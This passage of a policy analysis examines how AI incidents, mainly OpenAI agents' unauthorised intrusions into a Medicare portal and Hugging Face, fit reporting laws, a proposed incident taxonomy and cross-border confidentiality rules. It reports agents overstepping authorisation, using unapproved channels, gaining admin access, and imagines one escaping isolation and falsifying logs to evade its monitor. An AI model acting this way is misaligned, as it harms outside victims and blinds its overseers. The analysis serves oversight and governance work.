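California's SB 53 was in force during both incidents. Neither caused death, bodily injury or damage near $1 billion, so three of the law's four categories of critical safety incident did not apply. The fourth is deception, and Arnold and Llerena checked whether the Hugging Face attack met each part of its definition.

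Arnold and Llerena think it possible but unproven that the agents deceived OpenAI, since the agents may have used every available means to solve a task without trying to hide anything. The exclusion for evaluations arguably does not apply, because OpenAI was testing the models' skill at cyberattacks in a closed environment and had not planned for an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena consider the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest part to show, because the actual harm fell far short of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

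They were writing in July, before OpenAI published its fuller account on 26 August, which strengthens the case on both deception and catastrophic risk. The agents had communicated for weeks through channels OpenAI had not approved, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that it revealed no greater risk of catastrophe. But an agent can get round a control without deceiving the people who set it up, and there is still little published evidence of deception.

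Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a California state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". He was probably right, but the August account makes the question closer than it looked when he spoke. If the attack did qualify, OpenAI's report was due by 4 August.

Arnold and Llerena object to the design of the test. A developer often cannot tell whether a model deceived it, or whether an event points to greater risk, until somebody has investigated. A report is meant to start that investigation, so a law that requires the answers first defeats the purpose. Their objection is persuasive when a developer does not yet understand its own agent's behaviour, which was largely OpenAI's position in July.

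The Medicare intrusion was further from the threshold. The agent got round the portal's controls, but there is no public evidence that it deceived OpenAI. On the author's reading, SB 53 did not require a report.

New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force. Its categories are the same, so it would probably have produced the same results with a shorter deadline.

The table gives the result under each set of rules. Where an event was probably not reportable, the date shows when a report would have been due if it had been. A dagger marks the author's reading, which no authority has confirmed. Deadlines are counted from 11 August for the Medicare portal and 20 July for Hugging Face.

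| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| OECD definitions | Hazard†; no deadline or recipient | Incident, probably not serious†; no deadline or recipient |
| EU: Article 73 | Not reportable† | Not reportable† |
| EU: Article 55 and the Code | Probably not reportable†; 16 August, to the AI Office | Reportable as a serious cybersecurity breach†; 25 July, to the AI Office |
| California: SB 53 | Not reportable†; 26 August, to Cal OES | Not reportable, according to Cal OES; 4 August, to Cal OES |
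| New York: RAISE Act (not yet in force) | Not reportable†; 14 August, to the state's Department of Financial Services | Probably not reportable†; 23 July, to the same department |

In August, OpenAI publicly asked California to toughen SB 53, a law it had once fought, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI has already had to disclose an embarrassing incident, so it has an interest in making its competitors do the same. But its request also amounts to acknowledging that the law's threshold missed an event it considered unprecedented.

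### The breaches at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement, and The Next Web reports that none of them triggered California's law. Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Anadolu Agency (July 2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports that the tests date back to April, so about three months passed between the earliest test and the disclosure at the end of July. It is less clear how long Meta took.

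The Gemini intrusions, which Google took nearly two months to make public, happened during a cybersecurity test in May, according to the Ukrainian news item *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* on bzh.life.

By comparison, OpenAI was quick to disclose the Hugging Face intrusion publicly, ten days after it began. This was partly because Hugging Face had noticed the attack and announced it, which gave OpenAI's investigators a public account to compare with their own records. In the Australian case, nobody outside OpenAI knew that anything had happened, and OpenAI took 84 days to give notice.

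Delays can be much shorter when a developer monitors its models. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm that sounds if they use the internet in unapproved ways. He said this had let the company warn the New South Wales government of another hack within 48 hours. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no breaches of Australian government sites.

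### Whether anyone owed Australia notice

The European and American reporting laws did not entitle Australia to be told about an intrusion into its own website. They direct reports to the authority with power over the developer or the market, wherever the damage occurs. Even if the Medicare breach had been reportable under all of these laws, OpenAI could have reported it on time to the EU and Californian authorities without informing the Australian government.

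Those authorities would not have had to pass the information on either. SB 53 lets California send reports to its legislature, its governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to the text on CounselStack. That list does not include foreign governments. Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act does allow the Commission and member states to exchange information with countries with which they have confidentiality agreements, but does not require them to. Arnold and Llerena recommend using this provision.

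Australia has laws against breaking into computers. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that policymakers should consider enforcing such laws before writing new ones. A prosecution might deter further careless testing, but it could begin only after somebody found the intrusion. In this case, Services Australia learned of it from the company that would be the suspect.

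For the time being, Australia depends on Kwon's promise that OpenAI will now notify affected parties at once, "even if we don't fully understand the situation". The victim would then be told before any regulator, which is the right order when a system may still be exposed.

### Would a common report have shortened the delay?

A common report could have shortened only the last 30 of the 84 days that Australia waited, because OpenAI did not know about the intrusion for the first 54. Better monitoring by OpenAI or better detection by Services Australia might have saved those 54 days.

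A reporting deadline could have shortened the remaining 30 days. If OpenAI had been required to report to Australia within 72 hours of discovery, notice would have arrived by 14 August, 27 days earlier than it did. A five-day deadline would have brought notice forward by 25 days, and a 15-day deadline by 15 days. These figures assume that the report goes straight to the victim. If it went to the developer's home authority instead, officials there would first have to assess it and decide whether to forward it.

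A shared form would have done little by itself. The OECD already had one, and the Commission had published its own template for general-purpose AI models on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). OpenAI seems to have lacked a rule about when to use one. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had been trying to work out a standard for its voluntary disclosures, and that a mandatory framework would set "clear expectations". He had an interest in that explanation, since it makes the delay look like uncertainty rather than reluctance, but it is consistent with the gap in the law.

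The reporting threshold would have to be low enough to include the event, as it is in Moran's bill in Congress, which covers attempts at unauthorised access. If that bill had been law and the Commerce Secretary had designated the model, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare portal incident to the US government by 18 August. The US government would then have had to decide whether to tell the Australian government.

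An agreed contact would also have helped. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to see the email and five days to confirm the weakness, and the prime minister's office heard about it four days after that. An office that expected such reports and had staff on call could have removed much of that delay, even without any new duty on OpenAI.

In the Hugging Face incident, the most valuable time was lost before the attack. OpenAI staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May, more than six weeks before the main intrusion. A duty to report such near misses might have forced somebody to ask what the agents were doing, provided the team that saw the behaviour had told the people responsible for reporting it. After the attack, no realistic deadline would have sped up notification much, because OpenAI told Hugging Face a day after understanding its own role.

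## What would a common taxonomy for frontier incidents have to record?

A common taxonomy for frontier incidents has to record how control failed as well as who was harmed. The agent in the Medicare intrusion did little or no damage, so a list of harms would leave most of that entry blank. An official in another country would still want to know that an unreleased model had acted without permission, that nobody noticed for weeks, and whether the developer had fixed the cause.

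### Eight fields for a frontier incident

The stage at which an incident happened (training, testing, internal use or after release) affects what a foreign government can do about it. While a model is under test, one company has it and can switch it off. After release, the same fault may be in products all over the world, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are public.

The taxonomy also needs a field that separates a person's misuse of a model from unauthorised action by the model itself. In one case of misuse, a China-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries, and other governments needed to look out for the group. The field needs an "unknown" option because nobody could identify the operator or the model behind a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. *Stress-testing AI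 incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) includes both cases in the ten incidents it uses to test a set of rules for deciding when an incident calls for an international response.

Theft of model weights needs its own field because the developer can often see the theft but not what the thief does next. Gomez and colleagues would escalate such a theft before anyone has confirmed harm, as they would when a developer loses control of a model or a model helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction. They give three reasons: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single party can see both the danger and the resulting harm.

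A common taxonomy would have to record more about containment than whether an incident was "resolved". Gomez and colleagues distinguish between stopping the spread, regaining control, repairing the affected systems and undoing the effects on society. Hugging Face stopped the attack on its servers, but nobody can be sure of retrieving every copy of the test material that the agents made public.

A common taxonomy would have to record the harm an incident caused and the harm it could have caused in separate fields, because a single score can't show both. In one of the ten cases, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in less than three minutes and obtained about 1.5 million access tokens. On a five-level scale, Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm at 2 or 3 and the harm an attacker could have done at 4 or 5.

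The country field should separately record where the developer is, where the model was running, and where the harm occurred or could have occurred. The last field is the suspected cause, with a level of confidence. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) warns that incident reports may contain little technical information, so it labels causes as either "known" or "potential".

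### How the published proposals compare

No published proposal has all eight fields, mainly because the designers had other purposes. The template by Sidhu and colleagues comes closest to a usable report form. Its mandatory fields include the start, detection and end dates, the name and version of the model, the affected parties and the suspected contributing factors. Reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, and describe what the system did separately from why it did it. But the template has no field for stage, near misses or countries. Sidhu and colleagues wrote their monitoring guidelines for systems already in use, which may explain why the template has a release date but no way to record that a model was still being tested.

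The seven dimensions that Wei and Heim propose describe a reporting system more than an incident. Five cover matters such as the system's policy goal, who sends and receives reports, and whether reporters stay anonymous. The other two are the type of incident (safety, rights or security) and how far the risk has materialised, which has four levels: a hazard, a situation in which the hazard is exposed to the outside world, a near miss and a harm event. Under the OECD's definitions, the first three would all be hazards.

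Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has published components for a mandatory reporting scheme. They cover the type of incident, the nature and severity of harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. CSET deliberately kept them general. It also recommends an independent agency to investigate what a reporter cannot see.

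Gomez and colleagues started with 27 candidate fields and reduced them to eight criteria. They dropped intent because officials can rarely establish it during a first assessment, and the deployment environment because no comparable area of safety uses it at that stage. Those are good reasons to leave both out of an alarm, but a taxonomy also has to support later comparison. A developer knows from the start whether its model has been released, and officials can record whether a person directed the action without deciding what that person intended.

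The public databases have useful categories but often lack the facts to fill them in. In the AI Incident Database, one of the older CSET fields distinguishes harm from a near miss. Annotators marked 41 of 100 incidents as harm and 15 as near misses, and could not tell for the other 44. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* takes its incidents from the same database and uses a language model to sort them by cause, type of harm and severity, a method that *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) presented as a proof of concept. The tracker's categories can be very broad. According to *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), 314 of its 1,498 incidents in June 2026 came under "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". An agent's escape would probably be put in the same category as a 2018 incident that affected warehouse workers.

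| Field | Sidhu and colleagues | Wei and Heim | CSET | Gomez and colleagues | Public databases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | No | No | Could go under circumstances | No | MIT: before or after deployment |
| Misuse or unauthorised action | Partly, under contributing factors | No | Could go under type of incident | Loss of control only | MIT: human or AI, intended or not |
| Theft of weights | No | Could go under security incidents | Could go under type of incident | Yes | No separate field |
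| Containment | End date only | No | No separate component | Yes | No |
| Harm done | Yes | Yes or no | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harm that was possible | No | Yes or no | Yes | Yes, for near misses | Near miss or not, in the older CSET fields |
| Countries | No | No | Could go under circumstances | Yes | Location of the incident |
| Cause and confidence | Cause, without a confidence level | No | Technical data | Yes | Cause, "known" or "potential" |

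### Would two officials choose the same label?

Researchers usually use Cohen's kappa to measure how much two people agree when classifying the same cases, after correcting for chance. If *p* is the share of cases on which they agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), so perfect agreement gives 1. Two officials who agree on 80% of incidents, when chance alone would produce 50%, have a kappa of 0.6.

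Coders seem to agree more about an incident's harm than about its causes. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) measured coders' agreement on 150 incidents involving children and found it acceptable for categories of harm but only moderate for how the system failed and for "worst-case" flags. This is discouraging for a frontier taxonomy, which depends heavily on causes and on harm that might have happened.

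Raters agree more when the questions are narrow and the rulebook is good. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted failures of AI services into four root causes, and a check on 31 incidents gave a kappa of 0.89. Before the main round, two raters tried a draft rulebook on about a fifth of the incidents, discussed their disagreements and revised the rules. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) also reports 0.89, for two researchers who identified the work tasks involved in 100 incidents.

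*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports perfect agreement, but only between its author and one other engineer on 20 incidents. Two people who disagree on one case in ten would still match on all 20 about 12% of the time. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) tested a taxonomy of AI security incidents with three coders on five incidents, and their agreement index averaged 0.71. Some of the disagreement was about whether an incident would generalise to other cases, which is what a government most needs to know when it hears of a near miss.

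A language model could apply the labels more cheaply. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, a model's agreement with the researchers rose from a kappa of 0.76 to 0.97 after they revised its instructions. But they measured the improvement on the same 100 incidents, so the higher figure probably overstates how well the model would agree with them on new incidents.

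None of these studies compared officials from different countries. Their coders also worked from the same accounts, whereas two governments may have different evidence about one event. A shared definition would therefore need a shared procedure for applying it. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) treats standards and assessment procedures as separate layers for this reason, and notes that most jurisdictions have neither a standard taxonomy nor a systematic procedure for AI incidents.

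### Why the number of incidents misleads

Once governments have common labels, they will be tempted to count. Mengesha and colleagues identify four problems with raw counts:

- without standard questions, two analysts may count different things;
- a more harmful system looks the same as a more widely used one;
- missing data can pass for an absence of harm;
- totals depend on how willing people are to report.

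To deal with the first problem, Mengesha and colleagues specify who is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count and over what period. They then estimate harm and exposure separately. Exposure is how much opportunity there is for harm, such as the number of chatbot conversations or tasks given to agents.

Suppose that reported incidents involving AI agents double in a year while the use of agents triples:

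| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 40 | 80 | Doubles |
| Agent tasks | 10 million | 30 million | Triples |
| Reported incidents per million tasks | 4.0 | 2.7 | Falls by a third |
| Actual incidents, if developers report half in year 1 and a quarter in year 2 | 80 | 320 | Quadruples |
| Actual incidents per million tasks | 8.0 | 10.7 | Rises by a third |

The third row suggests that agents are becoming less dangerous, although the first row alone could make headlines as a sign of the opposite. Mengesha and colleagues would call the trend "mitigating" because exposure is growing while harm per use is falling. But if developers have become less willing to report, as in the last two rows, the true trend is "escalating". Even if reporting habits haven't changed, the figures might be too rough to show whether the rate fell. If each of the four estimates in the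 first two rows could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, there is about a one-in-four chance that the rate rose.

The number of people an entry covers also varies. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But some of the 2025 entries covered many people, so the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025.

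California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report both collisions and miles driven, which shows what better data would look like. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared those records with press-based reports in the AI Incident Database. The press-based reports appeared on average 170 days after the event, so a count for recent months would be too low. Abraham and colleagues concluded that statistical models alone could not determine the level of risk from such data, and that experts should use the models to inform their judgement.

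No government has a record of frontier agent use comparable to miles driven. The UK AI Security Institute could report unauthorised activity as a share of its test runs only because it knew how many runs it had started. Developers could report their total agent use once or twice a year, separately from any incident. For catastrophic risks, though, even a good rate would be of little use, because one near miss can reveal a dangerous fault long before there are enough cases to show a trend.

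### A nuclear scale for near misses

MIT's tracker rates harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Gomez and colleagues found that a five-level scale worked poorly for diffuse harms. Under the scale's written criteria, sexualised deepfakes that peaked at about 6,700 images an hour scored 3 in several categories but did not reach level 4 in any. The deepfakes reached level 4 when the researchers assessed them as a group, so the rating depended on how they drew the boundaries of the incident.

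The best-known severity scale in another field is the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced in 1990 so that countries could quickly explain how serious a nuclear event was. Its seven levels cover incidents (1 to 3) and accidents (4 to 7), and level 0 is for events with no safety significance. Its designers intended each level to be about ten times as severe as the one below.

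The country where the event happened assigns the level. Its officials consider the effects on people and the environment, the damage to barriers and controls inside the plant, and the loss of "defence in depth", the successive safeguards meant to prevent an accident. The event gets the highest rating that any of the three criteria produces. The country may later revise its rating. Japan initially rated the 2011 Fukushima accident at level 4 and raised it to level 7 a month later.

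INES rates near misses using a criterion called defence in depth. Officials estimate the worst that could have happened and how many safeguards were still in place. An event that harmed nobody can rate at most level 3 on this criterion. For example, a 1989 fire at the Vandellós plant in Spain, which disabled several safety systems but released no radiation, is rated level 3. The cap reserves the top levels for real accidents, whereas CSET's scale can put a near miss at the top.

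An AI scale could copy this structure, but the ratings would be less reliable. Engineers know how much radioactive material a reactor holds, which puts an upper limit on a release. Nobody has a comparable limit for a capable model, and experts disagree widely about the worst it could do. Nuclear safeguards are also easier to count because engineers design them to fail independently. An AI agent that gains administrator access might disable its monitor, its network restrictions and its log in one step.

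Counting the remaining safeguards is still easier than estimating the probability of a catastrophe, provided the developer listed the safeguards beforehand. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* would require such a document, a "national security case" that the developer writes before deploying a frontier system. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would be reportable. For example, if the case claimed that a test environment had no internet access, an agent that got online from it would disprove the claim, whether or not it did any harm.

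Harm that has already happened is easier to grade. Gomez and colleagues point to the EU's rules for digital failures at financial firms, whose thresholds include 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and losses of €100,000. Officials can often estimate such figures within days. These thresholds are also far lower than California's threshold for catastrophic harm, so a taxonomy that used them would record many incidents that California's law leaves out.

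### Coding an invented near miss

Suppose a Canadian developer is testing an unreleased agent on servers in Ireland. The agent's task is to find faults in a copy of a waterworks' control software. The test files contain the address of the real waterworks, in a Portuguese town of 40,000 people, and a password that still works. The agent logs in and opens the page that controls the chlorine dose. An engineer at the waterworks notices the unfamiliar session and cuts it off before anything changes.

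The table codes this event twice, for an alert the day after it and for an update four weeks later. The near-miss level follows a rule based on the nuclear model. When the possible harm is severe, an event rates 3 if at most one safeguard was left and 2 if two were left.

| Field | Alert, day 1 | Update, week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Testing before release | Unchanged |
| Misuse or unauthorised action | Unauthorised action by the model; medium confidence | Same; high confidence |
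| Theft of weights | No sign of it | Logs confirm that nobody copied the weights |
| Containment | Developer has stopped the test; the password still works | Complete; the waterworks has changed the password |
| Harm done | None known | None, apart from the cost of inspection |
| Harm that was possible | Severe: unsafe drinking water for a town | Severe but less likely: an automatic limit on chlorine was working |
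| Countries | Developer: Canada; servers: Ireland; target: Portugal | Unchanged |
| Suspected cause | Real address in the test files; low confidence | Real address and working password in the test files; high confidence |
| Near-miss level | 3, provisional: only the engineer was left | 2: the engineer and the automatic limit were left |

The alert is useful even though its rating later falls. On the first day, Portugal learns that the password still works, and other governments can ask their own developers whether any test files contain real addresses. Under the OECD's definitions, the whole event would be a "serious hazard". An official who received only that label would not learn that the password still works or know to ask developers about their test files.

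Officials could also dispute the rating. A Canadian official might count the developer's monitoring system as a third safeguard and propose level 1, and a Portuguese official might reply that the system had failed to detect the login. With the eight fields, they could at least see exactly where they disagreed.

### One detailed taxonomy or a short common core

Governments could agree on one detailed taxonomy, or on a short core to which each country adds its own fields. The argument for detail is that analysts can only study what was recorded. If the core omits an agent's access to outside tools, for example, analysts may never discover that a particular kind of access led to most escapes. National additions would not fill that gap, because each country might record tool access differently.

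But a detailed taxonomy would take longer to negotiate, and officials would have to leave much of it blank in the first days after an incident. The OECD's 29-criteria form has existed since early 2025 without becoming a common standard. The agreement studies also suggest that people apply a few clear categories more consistently than many subtle ones. Governments that regulate different things don't need to agree on every category. The EU can keep its categories for breaches of fundamental rights, and California can keep its four kinds of critical safety incident, while both fill in the same core fields.

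The short core is the better choice. It would contain the eight fields, a reference number, the dates, and the names of the model and its developer. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that the receiving body assign the number, so that later reports can update the first one. The core should also include a plain description of what the system did, because analysts could later apply a more detailed taxonomy to that text.

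The cause field needs a few fixed options as well as free text, so that investigators can find recurring faults. Gomez and colleagues group incidents by whether the root cause is technical, capability-related or contextual. These groups are coarse, but they would let an official in one country search another country's records for similar cases. The waterworks incident would come under "contextual", along with other tests whose setup accidentally included a real target.

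Governments could test the core before adopting it. Officials from several countries could code the same ten or twenty past incidents separately and compare their answers. They could then rewrite the definition of any field they often disagreed on, or move that field to the national additions. Gomez and colleagues recommend similar exercises for their own criteria, because different assessors might apply them differently.

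## Can a report cross a border without exposing secrets?

A report can usually cross a border without exposing secrets, because a government can often protect itself without knowing the secret details. In the invented waterworks incident, Portugal needs to know that a password still works, but it doesn't need the password itself. It is harder to warn another government about unfixed software flaws or a model's newly discovered dangerous capabilities without revealing sensitive details. The law can also block a report that contains no major secrets. EU authorities may send confidential information only to certain foreign bodies, and California's reporting law names no foreign recipients.

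### Six kinds of sensitive content

Suppose a Californian developer is testing an unreleased agent. The agent discovers an unknown flaw in the software that isolates its test environment, a product that thousands of organisations use. It escapes through the flaw, copies patient files from a hospital group in Osaka and falsifies its logs to hide this from the developer's monitor. Japanese police open an investigation. American intelligence officers already know, from a source inside a foreign hacking group, that the group is looking for the same flaw.

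A full account of this event would contain all six kinds of sensitive content that governments worry about.

| Content | In the example | Whom disclosure could harm | Is the warning still useful without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | How the developer's monitor works | The developer | Yes |
| Unpatched vulnerability | The flaw in the isolation software | Everyone who uses the software | Only partly |
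| Dangerous capability finding | The agent found the flaw by itself in 40 minutes | Future victims, if others learn how to repeat it | Yes, if the fact stays in and the method comes out |
| Personal data | The patients' files | The patients | Yes |
| Criminal evidence | Server records that the police have collected | The victims and the suspect, if disclosure spoils the case | Usually |
| Intelligence source | The informant in the hacking group | The informant, and later intelligence work | Yes, but it may seem less urgent |

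Personal data are the easiest to leave out of a report. Another government may want to know that the agent copied about 9,000 medical records, but it has no use for the records themselves.

Trade secrets are a weaker objection to reporting than developers sometimes suggest. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises the EU's AI Act for failing to distinguish publication from confidential disclosure to a regulator. Publication can help a competitor copy a product, whereas a regulator has a legal duty to keep what it learns confidential. A foreign regulator may have the same duty under its own law, but the developer has less reason to trust it, particularly if the regulator's country has a competing developer it wants to help.

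The unpatched vulnerability is the hardest detail to share. Recipients need the name of the isolation software to know what to protect, but an attacker who obtains the warning could use the name to find the weakness. No wording avoids this conflict, so the sender has to restrict who receives the name and set how long they must keep it secret.

A capability finding is easier to separate from its sensitive details. Other developers would benefit from knowing that an agent can find such a flaw unaided, but they don't need the instructions and tools that led to the discovery. Governments may want to keep even the finding itself secret when they use the model themselves. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions reports that Anthropic engineers help the National Security Agency use the Mythos model in cyber operations against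 adversaries. If the reports are correct, an incident report on a weakness in Mythos would also describe a weakness in an intelligence agency's tool.

### What Article 78 of the AI Act allows

Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain under the Act (reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*). It protects trade secrets and source code, inspections and audits, public and national security, criminal and administrative proceedings, and classified information. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data and must delete it as soon as they no longer need it for the original purpose. The deletion rule suits an alert but could hamper a shared registry, where an analyst might want to compare a new escape with one from five years earlier.

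Paragraph 5, the route out of the EU, sets four conditions for exchanging confidential information with another country:

- the exchange is necessary;
- it complies with the relevant international and trade agreements;
- the recipient is a "regulatory authority";
- the two sides have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection.

The third condition could exclude the bodies best able to understand a frontier incident. The UK AI Security Institute is not a regulator, and Japan AISI mainly gives technical advice. On a strict reading, the EU's AI Office could send a confidential report to a British regulator with little expertise in frontier models, but not to the institute that tests them. The British government could try to solve this by having a regulator receive the report and consult the institute, if the confidentiality arrangement allowed it.

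The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, has a similar clause that covers a wider group of recipients. According to the text that the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, authorities may exchange sensitive information with "relevant authorities" of other countries under comparable arrangements. An AI institute could plausibly count as one, so EU lawmakers could remove the difficulty by using the same words in the AI Act.

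Authorities don't need to rely on paragraph 5 to share a warning that contains nothing confidential. Paragraph 4 preserves their existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including in cross-border cooperation. It creates no new power, and it leaves open whether "cross-border" includes countries outside the EU. Still, an official who had removed the secrets from a report would have a good argument for sending the rest to authorities in Tokyo.

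Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and it does not affect member states' responsibility for national security. If an agent built only for a defence ministry broke out of its network, the AI Office might therefore never receive a report to share. The exclusion does not cover a commercial model just because a defence ministry also uses it. The developer would still have to file the usual reports on the commercial version, although the ministry could keep its own experience of the model secret.

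### California's list of recipients

SB 53's list of permitted recipients includes the federal government but no foreign government. Before sending a report to anyone on the list, Cal OES or the state's attorney general must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, according to the text on CounselStack. The law does not expressly forbid sending a report abroad, but the list implies that other recipients are not permitted, and a cautious state lawyer would probably advise against it.

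A report could also cross the border indirectly, through the federal government. Cal OES can pass it to a federal agency, and SB 53 sets no rule for what that agency does next. The report's exemption from public records requests would not apply there, because it covers only requests under California's own records law. The agency would have to rely on the separate exemptions for trade secrets and classified information in the federal Freedom of Information Act. Before writing a candid report, a developer might therefore want to know whether the state intends to forward it.

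The annual summary will not fill the gap, because Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or US national security. In the example, Cal OES would probably have to remove the name of the isolation software if the flaw were still unfixed. The summary could also appear up to a year after the event.

A developer can avoid most of these limits by sending its report abroad itself. It owns the trade secrets, so it can waive their protection, and neither SB 53 nor Article 78 stops it from telling a foreign government about its own model. A reporting form could also include a box the developer ticks to let the authority forward the report to named countries. California would probably have to amend its law before Cal OES could rely on that consent with confidence. A developer also can't consent on behalf of patients, the police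 or an intelligence agency.

### Originator control, classification and export controls

Originator control means that recipients of shared information may pass it on only with the supplier's consent. In the example, Washington might tell London about the flaw. If London then wanted to warn Ottawa, it would first have to ask Washington, which might have promised to ask the developer. The rule makes governments more willing to share because they keep some control over where their information goes. It also adds a delay at each step, and these delays do the most harm when a problem is spreading fast.

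The AI Act has only a weak form of this rule. An authority must consult the authority that supplied confidential information before disclosing it, but only when the information concerns certain high-risk systems that police, border or asylum authorities use and disclosure would endanger public or national security. The Cyber Resilience Act goes further and requires the supplying authority's prior agreement. A sharing channel could reduce the delay by having the sender consent in advance, for instance to disclosure to any recipient that runs the affected software.

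Once officials add classified intelligence to a report, only people with security clearance can read it, and the engineers who would have to fix the flaw may not have clearance. Intelligence agencies deal with this by writing "tear-line" reports, which put a less secret version below a line so that they can share it separately with others. In the example, the part below the line could include the instruction to protect the software within a day but leave out the hacking group.

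Frontier models are also becoming more closely associated with security work, where secrecy is normal. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* observes that people now routinely call AI models "capabilities", a military term, and that the British and American testing bodies have shifted their emphasis from safety to security. If more officials come to see models as security assets, more of them will regard model failures as secrets.

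Export controls can stop a transfer even between governments that trust each other. In June 2026 the US imposed temporary restrictions that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and it lifted those on Fable 5 in July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days of the offer, according to Chatham House. Britain asked for an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites a source who gave the request "zero chance" and officials who thought any relaxation would more likely apply to everyone.

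Those restrictions covered access to models. A plain account of an incident contains no model and probably falls outside such controls. A technical annex is riskier, because American rules can treat giving controlled technical information to a foreigner as an export. There is a precedent for an exemption. In 2017 the some 40 countries that coordinate export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed that some of their controls on hacking software would not apply to information people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. A similar exemption for AI incidents would spare engineers from consulting an export lawyer during an emergency.

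### From Brussels or Sacramento to London or Tokyo

The table shows how far a report could lawfully be shared under confidentiality rules. The answers are interpretations of the legal texts and have not been tested in court.

| Route | Full confidential report | Warning without the secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Brussels to London | Only to a regulator, under a confidentiality arrangement; probably not directly to the AI Security Institute | Probably |
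| Brussels to Tokyo | Only to a regulator, under a confidentiality arrangement; probably not directly to Japan AISI | Probably |
| Sacramento directly to London or Tokyo | Probably not | Arguably, since a general warning is not the report itself |
| Sacramento to Washington, then abroad | SB 53 allows the first step; the second depends on federal rules and on the White House | Yes, if Washington agrees |
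| Developer directly to London or Tokyo | Yes, apart from personal data and anything under export control | Yes |

None of these routes requires an authority to send anything. The EU could conclude confidentiality arrangements with Britain and Japan without changing the AI Act, so opening that route mostly requires diplomacy. Sending reports directly from California would probably require new legislation.

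### The American block on British testing

Governments may also stop sharing for political reasons. In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which draws on Politico. Anthropic did not give the institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, which the company said was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for testing there. The EU's cybersecurity agency had no access to Mythos 5.1 either.

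A senior US official explained the request to Politico by saying that these were American companies and that the White House had the same policy for "every new frontier model". Before partners received the models, officials wanted to review them and make sure US systems were secure. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says instead that the aim was to make sure the models themselves were secure. The difference affects how long such a block might last, because American officials can finish protecting their own systems within weeks, but doubts about a model could justify a delay of almost any length.

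The policy didn't always make the British wait until after release, and it may have been less uniform than the official suggested. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before it came out. American testers may have finished with that model sooner.

The US reversed the request in October. The Telegraph first reported the reversal on 11 October, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access. Asked in an interview whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

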